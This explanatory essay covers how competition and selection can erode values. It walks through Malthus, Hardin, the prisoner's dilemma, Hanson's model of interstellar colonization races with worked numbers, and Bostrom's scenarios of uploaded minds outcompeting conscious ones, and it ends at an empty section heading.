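# Moloch and the Hardscrabble Frontier: How Competition Could Erode Value, and What Could Stop It

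## How competition can destroy what the competitors value

Value erosion is the lasting loss of things worth having because competitors who give them up win. The worry applies to any long contest in which resources go to whoever is best at getting more resources. Leisure, art, friendship and care for the weak all take time or resources. If competitors who do without them grow a little faster or fight a little better, and nothing interrupts the contest, the eventual winners may have none of these things and may not miss them, even if nobody intended that result.

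Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could turn out well, and value erosion is the bad case. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies had more people and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably have refused the change if they had been given the choice. The loss of health was not permanent, since farming societies eventually produced industrial ones whose members live far longer. Still, foraging vanished from nearly the whole planet without anyone having judged it worse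 than farming.

### Subsistence, pasture and selection

Part of the argument dates to 1798, when the English political economist Thomas Robert Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* that unchecked population grows geometrically (by a constant multiple) while food grows only arithmetically (by a constant amount). He put the doubling time for such a population at 25 years. If population and food both start at 1, and food rises by 1 every 25 years, then after 225 years population is 512 and food is 10.

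A population of 512 can't live on food for 10, so something has to limit its growth. In Malthus's account, much of that limit comes from poverty. When food is plentiful, people marry earlier and more of their children survive. The extra workers then compete for jobs, wages fall and food prices rise, until families can barely afford to replace themselves. A better plough therefore raises incomes for a while but permanently increases the population. The exact ratios matter little, because incomes return to subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output and keeps growing as long as people have anything to spare.

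The world economy has grown faster than the world's population over the last two hundred years, which looks like a refutation. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives two reasons for this growth, both of which could lapse: people want fewer children than they could support, and human beings reproduce slowly. But some groups do want many children. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control and in which the average woman bears nine. And if engineers learned to run copies of human minds on computers, a population of such copies could double in days. New territory would only delay the point at which population outgrows resources, because even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources in proportion to a fixed power of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes that.

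Assadi likewise suggests that the modern era may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian periods. On this account, technology has lately changed so fast that the institutions best suited to one level of it have not had time to displace the others before the next level arrived. If technology stopped changing, the best-suited institutions would have that time. Neither writer is making a forecast. One objection is that small families are common in rich countries today. A Malthusian has to reply that people who want large families will gradually make up more of the population, which depends on their children also wanting large families.

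Malthus's families suffer from one another's numbers, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin described the same problem on a pasture open to every herder in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and each extra cow earns its owner 100 but thins the grass, so that every herder loses 15. The owner gains 85 overall and adds the cow. If all ten herders do this, each gains 100 but loses 150, and ends up 50 poorer than before. No herder can fix this alone, because removing one cow would leave its owner another 85 worse off. Hardin saw pollution in a similar light, since a factory owner on the bank of a stream finds it hard to see why muddying the water should be forbidden. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". However, according to the encyclopedia article *Tragedy of the commons*, Elinor Ostrom later won a Nobel Prize for showing that local communities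 have often managed shared resources without rules from above.

Natural selection requires only three conditions, as the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The members of a population must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these traits. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes. Selection doesn't require genes, since children can inherit a habit by learning it. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can eat, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the population.

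Selection also works on things that don't want anything. Lewontin reports test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on strands of RNA, a molecule that an enzyme can copy. With a chemical present that hindered copying, the ordinary strand doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary strands grows about 40,000-fold in an hour. A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that inherit its traits, such as a gene, a family tradition or a self-reproducing colony. A selection effect is the tendency of a population to fill up with whichever types spread or survive best, whatever anyone intended.

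### Races that all the racers would rather avoid

Hardin's herders and Lewontin's bacteria illustrate two different mechanisms that writers on value erosion often treat as one. The herders are in a negative-sum race, a contest that leaves all participants worse off than an agreement they could have made.

In the smallest version, two neighbouring states, A and B, each have an income of 10. Arming costs 4. An armed state can seize 6 from an unarmed neighbour but nothing from an armed one. In the table, A's result comes first.

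| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **A arms** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

A does better by arming whether B holds back (12 instead of 10) or arms (6 instead of 4). The same is true for B, so both arm and end up with 6 each, when each could have had 10 if both had held back.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of its four payoffs, T > R > P > S. T is the temptation to defect alone (12 here), R the reward for mutual restraint (10), P the punishment when both defect (6) and S the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone (4). Any numbers in that order produce the same dilemma. Each state can reason its way to defection knowing only its own payoffs,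 without hating or misjudging the other.

Repeated play and enforceable treaties can both get players out of the trap. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect every time. Commenting on the experiment, John Nash pointed out that when a game has no fixed end, players can sustain cooperation by threatening to defect forever after the first betrayal. An enforceable treaty works even in a single round. If each state is fined 3 for arming, holding back yields 10 rather than 9 against a peaceful neighbour and 4 rather than 3 against an armed one. Holding back is then the better choice in both cases, and both states have reason to vote for the fine.

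### Competitors who want different things

Selection among values occurs when agents with certain goals gain resources faster than agents with other goals, and so come to dominate. It doesn't require the agents to race each other or to regret the outcome.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and grows 5% a year, while the other spends some on enjoyment and grows 4%. They never fight or take anything from each other.

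| Years | Second group's wealth, as a multiple of its start | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 28% |
| 200 | 2,550 | 13% |
| 300 | 129,000 | 5.4% |
| 500 | 329 million | 0.8% |

The share falls because the ratio between the two fortunes, (1.04/1.05)^t after t years, halves about every 72 years, even though their growth rates differ by only one percentage point. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold: the groups differ in how much they save, saving affects growth, and (by assumption) each generation keeps the habits of the last. The result depends heavily on that assumption. The figures would change if the second group's descendants could put off their enjoyment for five centuries, or if the first group's started taking holidays.

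Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) reached a harsher version of this result. It considers families that live forever and differ in their discount rates, meaning how much less they value a pleasure because it comes later. A family saves when the interest rate is above its discount rate and runs down its wealth when the interest rate is below it. In equilibrium, when nobody's position changes any more, the thrifty get to enjoy their wealth and reach "bliss", Ramsey's word for the most satisfaction that income can buy, while the improvident live at bare subsistence. These impatient families do worse than the group in the table, whose wealth at least keeps growing.

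Whether the most patient end up owning all the capital depends on the surrounding economy, not just on differences in patience. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied a model in which new agents keep arriving with no wealth. It can settle into a state in which only the most patient own capital, as in Ramsey, or into one in which less patient agents hold some too. Any one of three fairly ordinary policies, public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital, can shift the economy from the first state to the second.

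The second group is more than 300 million times richer than it was, even though its share has fallen to 0.8%. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive, perhaps without shrinking in number, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. Bostrom regards even the milder outcome as a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that the others would have put to more meaningful purposes.

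Whether that is right depends largely on where the growth comes from. If the first group's investments create wealth that would otherwise never have existed, the second group loses nothing and may even gain from trade. Bostrom allows for this, noting that agents with no worthwhile lives of their own could still be a net benefit if they increased the total enough. But if both groups are dividing a fixed stock, a group whose share falls from half to 0.8% has lost more than 98% of what it started with. Over a long enough future, this second case seems more relevant, because growth of 4% a year cannot plausibly continue forever on finite resources. The smaller share may also be insecure, since a group with less than a hundredth of the world's wealth keeps it only as long as the owners of the rest respect its property, and Bostrom doubts that they would do so indefinitely.

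### Where agreement runs out

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith complains that people too often conflate these two problems. The distinction matters in practice because negotiation affects them differently. If both sides dislike an arms race, each would be glad to see it end, so negotiating an end is an obvious solution, though it may be hard to carry out.

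Suppose state B in the arms-race table also likes arming for its own sake, as much as it would like 10 units of income. When both states arm, B's result rises from 6 to 16, while mutual restraint still gives it only 10. State A would gain 4 from restraint and could offer B up to that much to accept it, but this would bring B only to 14. So no treaty that requires B to disarm can leave both states better off than mutual arming does. (If B valued arming at less than 8, A could pay it enough to disarm.) The two could still agree to let B keep its weapons. If A disarmed and B agreed to seize only 3, they would end with 7 and 19, which is better for each than 6 and 16, though A would have to rely on B's word. To get B to disarm, A would have to defeat it or find a third party strong enough to force it.

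The group growing at 4% is in a similar position. It could pay the other group to slow down. But a group that cares only about growth would use the payment to grow, and would accept the deal only if it expected to end up larger than it otherwise would.

Over a long period, the first problem can also turn into the second. Assadi points out that competition may change what the competitors value, so that even if they later get a chance to stop, they will choose differently. Two states that begin by hating their arms race might, after enough generations of promoting people who are good at it, have leaders who admire it. Those leaders would not want to sign the treaty their predecessors wanted, even though it would still be available.

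## 1998: Hanson's model of a race to colonize the stars

Treaties and fines work only where someone can detect cheating. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson analysed a race to settle empty star systems in which nobody could do so. He asked how colonists at the outer edge of a wave of settlement would behave after the wave had spread for a very long time. His answer relies on a selection effect, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about what the colonists originally wanted.

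Guesses of that kind had shaped the debate about extraterrestrial civilizations. If such civilizations are common and some can travel between stars, it is odd that none has settled Earth. Astronomers who hoped to find them had to explain why they would spread slowly or stay at home.

Michael Papagiannis (1988) argued in *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* that a civilization could last millions of years only if its use of matter and energy practically stopped growing, because transporting resources between stars is unrealistic. In a 1984 article that Hanson quotes, he described this as natural selection, in which the civilizations that give up material growth for non-material goals survive and the galaxy fills with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

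Carl Sagan and William Newman reached a similar conclusion. In a 1983 passage that Hanson also quotes, they argued that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves soon after inventing apocalyptic weapons, so the ones that last long enough to colonize much of the galaxy are the least imperialistic. Newman and Sagan had already estimated how slowly such colonists might spread in *Galactic Civilizations* (1978). They treated colonists rather like muskrats, which head off in a random direction before they breed, and assumed that about one person in a hundred million emigrates each year. With slow population growth, a civilization some 210 light-years away would take about 30 million years to reach Earth. With zero growth, the nearest civilization would need about 13 billion years, roughly the age of the universe.

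These arguments are about which civilizations survive, while Hanson's is about which of the survivors' descendants end up farthest out, so a few exceptions can matter more than the typical case. Sagan and Newman acknowledged that their own argument requires mutual respect to hold "with very high precision" for every state and every individual. If even one colony is restless and its descendants inherit that restlessness, they may eventually occupy the frontier.

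Hanson also objected that both camps had built behaviour into their models. Some writers assumed that life fills every niche, and others that advanced beings outgrow expansion. Diffusion models like Newman and Sagan's fix in advance how emigration responds to crowding, whereas Hanson's colonists can choose how long to stay, how far to fly and what kind of ship to build.

### What the model assumes

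In the model, space is nearly empty except for oases, which are places rich in resources, such as stars. A seed is a craft that lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which then builds and launches more seeds. Hanson makes these assumptions:

- Colonists' values differ or can mutate, and colonies are independent enough to act on them.
- Whoever lands first at an empty oasis gets it. Nobody can enforce an earlier claim, because the seeds at the edge travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
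- The wave has spread for long enough, without running into a wave from elsewhere, for selection to settle behaviour at the edge.
- Technology no longer changes.
- Every oasis offers the same resources, and the space between oases is equally dangerous everywhere. (Hanson later allows for different kinds of oasis.)
- A seed flies much farther than the distance between neighbouring oases. It must commit to one target without knowing for certain whether someone has taken it, and it is too weak to try again if it fails.
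- Colonists behind the edge share the same preferences and technology, and are risk-neutral, meaning that they care about the average result of a gamble and not about its spread.

With varied values and independent colonies, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold as long as descendants inherit their ancestors' strategies. Hanson can assume both varied values and shared preferences behind the edge because, in his model, the variety matters early on, and the colonists who later fall behind descend from the edge's winners and inherit their preferences.

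Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that the short hops in Hanson's model provide them, while a civilization that sent craft directly to very distant targets would go through only a few.

Fixed technology is a strong assumption for a species at the start of its expansion. If ships kept improving, a colony that waited could overtake one that left early. Hanson finds the assumption plausible in the long run, once physical law is well known and engineers have explored a very wide range of designs.

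### How fast the edge moves

The central equation gives the number of seeds that one successful landing delivers, on average, to the next round of landings:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A(bx))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Expected number of surviving seeds per colony |
| x | Distance a seed flies |
| T | Time from one landing to the next |
| v | Speed of a seed, so that x/v is the flight time |
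| T − x/v | Time a colony spends at its oasis, also written s |
| R | Resources the colony has gathered by then, after paying for a launch site |
| C | Cost of launching one more seed |
| A | Number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight |
| b | How quickly dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy seeds |

A colony with resources R can launch R/C seeds, and dividing that by A gives G, the number that arrive. If it launches 300 seeds and one in a hundred survives the flight, G is 3. Colonists can also choose the seeds' speed and hardness (how well they withstand the journey), and both choices affect b and C.

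At the edge, every oasis ahead is empty, so any seed that survives its flight can settle. If some colonists kept pace with the edge while G was above 1, their numbers would grow every generation. Some of their descendants could give up a little of that growth to launch sooner or fly farther, and still multiply. These descendants would pull ahead and occupy the oases in front, leaving the other colonists behind the edge. Colonists with G below 1 would dwindle and disappear.

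A stable edge therefore moves at the highest speed at which colonists can still replace themselves. Its colonists follow the strategy that solves

maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1.

The condition describes who will be at the edge after everyone slower has fallen behind. It doesn't require anyone to want maximum speed for its own sake. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* contains the same idea in words: colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long become outnumbered by others.

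### A worked example with invented numbers

Hanson works with general functions, so every parameter in this example is invented. Let ln R = 0.10s − 0.0002s², with s in years. A colony starts with one unit of resources and initially grows at 10% a year, but its growth rate falls steadily to zero over 250 years. Let ln C = 5, so each seed takes about 148 units of resources. Let A = exp(0.5x), with x in light-years, so about 39% of the remaining seeds perish in each light-year. Seeds travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

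A colony exactly replaces itself when ln R − ln C = 0.5x. Solving for the distance gives

x = 0.2s − 0.0004s² − 10.

The flight takes 10x years, so the lineage advances at x/(s + 10x) of light speed.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Flight (light-years) | Years per generation | Speed of advance (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 66 | 0.0085 |
| 100 | 20 | 6.0 | 160 | 0.0375 |
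| 158 | 334 | 11.6 | 274 | 0.0424 |
| 200 | 1,097 | 14.0 | 340 | 0.0412 |
| 250 | 1,808 | 15.0 | 400 | 0.0375 |

A colony that leaves early has few seeds, so it can't send them far. Waiting gives it more seeds but loses time. The speed, x/s = 0.2 − 0.0004s − 10/s, peaks at s = √25,000, or about 158 years. The colony then launches 334 seeds over 11.6 light-years, and one survives.

The edge moves less than half as fast as the seeds. Newman and Sagan had stressed that a colonization wave moves more slowly than its ships, because each colony needs time to grow before it can launch its own. Even if the seeds flew at the speed of light, at the same cost and with the same losses, the edge in this example would reach only 0.068 of light speed.

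Another lineage might also stay 158 years and launch 334 seeds, but send them only 10 light-years. On average, 2.25 of them survive. With enough empty oases, ten generations would multiply this lineage more than 3,000-fold. But it advances at only 0.0387 of light speed, so it can have many descendants and still vanish from the edge. When the edge has travelled 1,000 light-years, the lineage is about 85 light-years behind, among oases that faster colonists have already had a chance to take.

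A lineage that cares about something besides spreading has a similar problem. Suppose that at launch, each of its colonies spends 20% of its resources on art or comfort and the rest on seeds. If it kept to the edge's timetable, it would average 0.8 survivors per colony, and after 50 generations its numbers would fall to about one seventy-thousandth of the original. It does better if each colony stays about 162 years before launching and its seeds fly 11.4 light-years. Its speed is then only 2.2% below the edge's, because a colony growing at nearly 4% a year can make up the missing fifth in about six years. Yet when the edge has travelled 10,000 light-years, the lineage is about 220 light-years behind and needs another 5,400 years to reach that point.

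By the same calculation, spending half the resources reduces the speed by 7%, and spending nine-tenths reduces it by 24%. The reductions are this small only if colonists postpone all their enjoyment until the launch. If a lineage instead diverted a fifth of its growth from the day it landed, so that ln R was a fifth smaller throughout, it would advance about 25% more slowly than the edge, which is slightly worse than if it spent nine-tenths of its resources at the end. Early enjoyment slows a lineage more because resources spent early can't compound.

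### Growth, loss and patience

The first of the 21 numbered results in Hanson's paper is that, on average, only one of a colony's seeds survives at the edge. In the example, 333 of every 334 seeds a colony builds are lost. Seeds that were tougher or took fewer resources to build would let the edge move faster, but its colonists would still only just replace themselves, which resembles Malthus's conclusion about the plough.

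Such losses make tough seeds very valuable. If the risk of destruction per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed per survivor to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then worth as much as a million with half the risk, or a thousand with a quarter of the risk. In the example, a colony would need only about 18 seeds with half the risk for one to survive the same 11.6 light-years, so it would be worth spending up to 18 times as much on each.

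Edge colonists also wait to launch until local growth has begun to slow, at least when the risk per light-year is constant. A colony's average growth since landing, measured in the number of seeds it could launch, starts far below its current growth rate because a new colony can't launch even one. As long as the current rate is above the average, waiting another year raises the average and with it the achievable speed. The colony should launch when the two rates are equal. In the example, both are 3.7% a year at launch. If growth never slowed, the average would never reach the current rate, and waiting would always be better.

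Hanson cautiously concludes that if our descendants want to stay competitive with the later wave, or have the values it would eventually favour, they should not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth slows down. So far, growth has sped up over the long run. But Hanson warns that the model leaves out technological change and attitudes to risk, which matter especially at the start of colonization.

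Small accidents of timing and distance make some colonists fall behind the edge, into regions where others have taken many of the oases. To analyse them, Hanson gives every landing a value U:

U = max (G · Q · U′)

Here Q is the chance that a surviving seed finds an open oasis, and U′ is the value of landing there. Colonists choose the strategy that maximizes the product, so they weigh how many descendants they will have against where those descendants will be.

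The worked example assumes the same risk in every light-year, which suits only the edge. Behind the edge, a seed facing constant risk would always do better to fly on than to land in a crowded region. Hanson points out that no seed would then ever land, so behind the edge the model needs a risk that rises as a flight goes on.

With that change, the wave can settle into a fixed shape that moves outward at the speed of its edge. Successive generations fall further behind, stay longer at each oasis and grow in number. As open oases become scarcer, colonists put more resources into finding out which ones others have taken, and accept kinds of oasis they would have passed over earlier.

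Unlike Ramsey's families, Hanson's colonists don't discount for time at all. The value of a landing depends only on its position relative to the edge of the wave. At the speed in the example, a landing 1,000 years later and 42 light-years farther out is worth exactly as much as one here and now. Colonists therefore have infinite patience for investments that keep up with the wave. But they are in a hurry, because anything that stays in one place falls farther behind every year. A garden that will be beautiful in a thousand years has no value to them unless it helps to launch seeds.

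The wave cannot take every oasis. Behind the edge, each colony must on average have at least one seed that settles, and a colony's finite resources limit how many seeds it can launch. In the example, a colony can launch at most about 1,800 seeds, so at least one surviving seed in 1,800 must find an open oasis. This guarantee is weak, because if seeds chose their targets blindly, it would hold even with 99.94% of the oases taken.

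Hanson also derives the lowest growth rate that colonists will tolerate, and this limit probably leaves more resources untouched. With the example's speeds and losses, the limit is 3.7% a year, which means doubling about every 19 years. Colonists would pass over resources that can't support such growth, however large they are.

### What the wave leaves behind

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling to ash but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly standing. An observer in a region the colonization wave had crossed would see much unused matter and starlight, few inhabitants, and occasional untouched oases like the solar system. Almost all of a colony's seeds leave together, and any colonists who remain want to follow as soon as possible if the exodus has slowed local growth.

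In a March 1999 message, Hanson explained that the race uses up the resources on which a seed can quickly grow into a launch site. If seeds grew faster on comets than on asteroids, for example, a star system might be left with many asteroids and few comets. Resources behind the leading edge are not necessarily used up, but they don't help colonists get ahead.

This would explain some astronomical observations that are puzzling if civilizations are common. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which Hanson cites, found that surrounding matter intercepted less than 1% of each star's light. Colonists in a hurry wouldn't build structures to catch the rest if the structures took too long to return the resources used to build them. Hanson acknowledges the simpler explanation that almost no star system ever produces a colonizing civilization. In that case, the model could still describe humanity's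 descendants.

If a wave did pass, it should have left evidence. Hanson expects a "wall" of new colonies at some distance from Earth, perhaps very far away. Near Earth, resources that support very fast growth should be rarer than physics alone would predict. There might be abandoned mines and launchers in their place, and remains of seeds that failed in flight.

The model's account of the regions behind the edge is less secure than its account of the edge. Hanson says that perhaps the most serious omission is slower waves of colonists with quite different preferences, who could live on what the first wave ignored. The paper suggests that a second wave can be disregarded if it starts from the same place and moves at well below 79% of the first wave's speed. The volume a wave covers grows with the cube of its speed, so a wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would cover about half the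 volume in the same time.

The lineages in the worked example are mostly faster than that. The one that spends half its resources when it launches moves at 93% of the edge's speed, so it could reach about 80% of the volume the edge has crossed. The one that spends nine-tenths could still reach about 43%. These figures assume that the leftover resources support growth as well as those the edge colonists used, which is doubtful because the first wave takes the best ones. Still, there might be a lot of room for other ways of life, even though none could hold the frontier.

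In a mailing-list message of 28 March 1998, Eugene Leitl, another reader of the paper, objected to the picture of an empty interior. He argued that the pioneers would produce mutant "squatters" who stayed put, and that other squatters would follow in any case. He added that a single squatter could fill a galaxy within a few hundred thousand years and leave artefacts the size of stars. Hanson answered on 2 April that this sounded plausible, but that the model didn't cover it and it wasn't clear how much such colonists would mutate.

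A year later Hanson accepted that a second wave might follow the first, then perhaps a third and a fourth, until squatters, life that stays for a long time, eventually filled the space. In that case a region could stay empty for a very long time but not forever, which weakens the case that the race destroys value everywhere and permanently. The squatters would also compete with one another, but for places to live, and the model does not show what they would have to give up.

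### Whether anyone could enforce a slower pace

Hanson had announced an early version of the paper on the same mailing list on 17 March 1998. Within a week Wei Dai, whom Hanson thanks in the paper for comments, questioned the assumption that nobody can own an empty oasis. Dai proposed that colonists in the same area could enforce the rules by attacking the descendants of anyone who broke them.

Hanson replied on 23 March that property rights could affect the outcome only by slowing colonization down. "Sooners", settlers who take land before they are allowed to, would therefore get ahead, and the resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead. In the worked example, police with the same technology as the sooners can go faster than the edge only by accepting more losses than they can replace. Each light-year of the sooners' lead would multiply the number of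 seeds the police need at the start by about 2.4, so making up ten light-years would take nearly 6,000 times as many. Punishing the sooners' descendants would also be difficult, because the law-abiding would have to shun every craft of unproven origin, and sooners who stayed ahead might not care.

Dai had also suggested that colonists across large stretches of the wave might share ancestry, in which case rights violations might occur only where two regions met. Hanson accepted that shared ancestry might make rights easier to enforce within a region, but thought that colonists in each region would still fear falling behind their neighbours, so the pressure for maximum speed would remain.

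On 26 March, in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Dai (1998) asked whether this pressure might apply only at the borders. If each region concentrated its resources there, the wave might leave the interiors relatively untouched, which was perhaps why nobody had observed such a wave. The next day Hanson said he doubted the interiors would stay untouched for very long, but that finding out would take a model.

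Neither of them supplied that model. The answer seems to depend partly on whether a faster neighbour could get ahead of a region and spread sideways across its path. If so, a region that guards only its flanks would find the oases in front of it taken. It also seems to depend on whether resources from the interior can help at the border. If they can, a region under pressure has a reason to burn them, and the interior doesn't stay untouched. If moving resources between stars is as unrealistic as Papagiannis thought, stripping the interior would gain the region little, and Dai's picture becomes more plausible.

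When Dai asked how enforceable rights would change the results, Hanson said they would make the model much more complicated. The outcome would then depend on what the owners want, which he didn't know how to predict, whereas a selection effect alone determines what colonists do and value in the model without such rights. The model's prediction is therefore precise only because the model leaves out coordination. The July 1998 version of the paper lists property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies as future work, and in Hanson (2008), frontier behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

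Members of the list discussed the question again in October 2000. Hal Finney doubted that an intelligent being would start such a race on purpose, and asked whether the first colonizing agency could prevent it by locking certain principles into its daughter colonies. Samantha Atkins asked why beings with enough time, resources and intelligence wouldn't find something better to do.

In Hanson's view, the outcome depended on the ability to coordinate and make binding commitments, not on intelligence, foresight or compassion. Firms that try to fix a high price are clever and well funded too, yet they usually undercut one another. A single colonizing agency could assign rights and take its time, but if any sooners got ahead, the police would reach each oasis after the sooners had left for the next. To stop them, the agency would need a way to project force farther and faster than reproducing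 colonists can travel, and Hanson found such a technology hard to imagine.

That reply deals with rebels who have already escaped, but Finney had asked about preventing them from arising. If every colony descended from one agency and copied its principles faithfully enough, selection would have no variety to act on, and one of the model's assumptions would fail. The copying would have to be extremely reliable, because in the worked example the edge passes through about 860 generations in its first 10,000 light-years, and a single lineage that broke the rules early could be far out of reach by the end.

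## 2004: Bostrom's case that only a single world order could steer evolution

Finney had asked whether one agency could fix the rules before any colonists left. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom argued that only a single world order could keep evolution on a good course. People might need such an order long before they reached another star, because copied minds competing for work on Earth could start a similar race. Hanson and Dai commented on the paper, which first circulated as a draft in 2001.

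Bostrom wanted to show that nobody has good grounds for confidence about where evolution is heading. He didn't predict a disaster, but he wanted to work out what people could do if evolution were heading somewhere bad.

### The Panglossian view

Bostrom calls the belief that evolution's past successes are a good reason to expect more the "Panglossian view". (Pangloss, a philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*, insists that everything is for the best.) The record does look encouraging. Simple replicators gave rise to animals with minds and language, and the last few centuries have brought longer lives, higher productivity and better science.

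Much of this may have been luck, though, and we can't tell from the record alone. If life began on a million planets and evolution usually went well, intelligent observers might appear on 900,000 of them. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets, observers would appear on only 1,000. In both cases, every observer would look back on an unbroken series of successes, because there would be no observers on the planets where life failed. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

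The selection effect applies only to the steps that observers need in order to exist. People could have wondered about their origins without the recent rise in life expectancy, so the effect does little to explain that rise away. But Bostrom relies mainly on a different objection, which would hold even if all the progress so far had been inevitable. Minds, play and affection were useful in the past but may stop being useful, even as evolution goes on producing ever more complex things.

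The Panglossian view still has adherents. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks criticizes thinkers who would welcome digital successors to humanity because evolution seems to tend that way.

### Mindless outsourcers and tireless workers

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" begin as uploads, copies of human minds that run on computers. To make one, engineers would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and build a working model from the resulting map of neurons and connections. Engineers later learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more. An upload then has little reason to keep its own arithmetic or language skills if it can rent better ones. Eventually it has little reason to make its own personal decisions either, because an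 executive module can scan its goals and manage its affairs.

Suppose an upload works ten hours a day, spending two on its accounts and earning 100 an hour for the rest. Hiring a module to do the accounts for 50 a day would raise its daily income from 800 to 950. This seems harmless, and so does hiring the next module. But over time, uploads that hire modules outcompete those that prefer to do such work themselves, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans.

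The end result may be a society with no conscious members. Bostrom compares these assemblies of modules to corporations and states, which are very complex but generally assumed to have no consciousness of their own. People value a company for what it does for human beings, and close it without remorse when it does nothing for them. A society made up entirely of such entities could be richer and cleverer than any in history and still contain no one whose welfare matters. Bostrom does not object to its members being machines, since he thinks a conscious mind on silicon would count for as much as one made of neurons.

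The scenario depends on two guesses. One is that standard parts would work well together. But a mathematics module might need a language module built to fit it, and then the most efficient unit could be something like a whole human mind. Bostrom sees no compelling reason to expect this, since the human design may be the best one only for brains that can't copy or rewire their parts. The other guess is that intelligence is possible without consciousness. If anything that reasons and plans well enough is conscious, the outsourcers' world would be full of conscious, if strange, minds.

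In Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, beings remain conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, sex, games, music, friendship and parenting for their own sake because the dispositions behind them once helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. In future, competition may instead favour endless, repetitive labour to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Bostrom uses "eudaemonic agents" to mean those who keep both consciousness and activities worth doing for their own sake.

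### Why present tastes may not last

People today are not tireless workers, and they don't try very hard to multiply. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Few do, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough, rather than a desire for descendants as such. Bostrom concludes that human nature is in "evolutionary disequilibrium", meaning people's tastes fit past conditions better than present ones.

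If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom expects that selection would gradually close the gap. People might come to want descendants for their own sake, or to feel an instinctive horror of contraception. Culture could cause the same change faster. In one study of Western women that he cites, Roman Catholics had about 20% higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. If that difference lasted and all children kept their parents' faith, the ratio of Catholics to others would grow about sixfold in ten generations. This is an upper limit, because children often leave their parents' faith.

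Disequilibrium can't explain dancing and poetry, however, since people already did both in the Stone Age, when their tastes presumably fitted their circumstances. A common explanation is that these activities are hard-to-fake signals of quality. Only a healthy peacock can grow and carry an enormous tail, so the tail shows a peahen that he is healthy. A good joke or a fine song may likewise be evidence of a good brain. If future minds also need to prove their quality, art and play might survive because of the effort and resources they take.

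Bostrom thinks this is possible but gives reasons not to count on it. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need because they would reproduce by copying. Future minds could also let an auditor inspect them directly, just as lenders already prefer bank statements to Rolex watches. Many costly displays also have little value in themselves, and Bostrom writes that a future signal might resemble either the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. The Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest, for example, held ceremonies at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed great quantities of wealth.

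The point about auditors is the most doubtful of these. In *Superintelligence 17*, an online reading group's discussion of a later book by Bostrom, one participant asked why men don't already court women with an accounting firm's app that vouches for their wealth, fitness and social skills. Another replied that the first man to try it would look odd, so the old custom persists even if a better one exists. That may be right, but some qualities, such as wit, are also harder to certify than a bank balance, because an auditor would have to see them displayed.

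### Dying out or dwindling

Property rights would largely determine whether eudaemonic agents died out or only dwindled as a share of the whole, like the group that grows at 4% beside one growing at 5%. Strict enforcement would let eudaemonic agents keep what they had and perhaps even claim some new territory, but Bostrom expects that more efficient competitors would reach most of the unclaimed resources first.

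Bostrom had earlier been less sure that dwindling would be a disaster. His *Existential Risks* (2002) outlines the same argument in eleven steps, but says dwindling "may or may not" be a disaster, depending on how much potential is wasted. The 2004 paper drops that qualification. Someone who cares more that good lives continue than about how much of the universe they fill could reasonably prefer the earlier version.

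### Keeping harmful variants from arising

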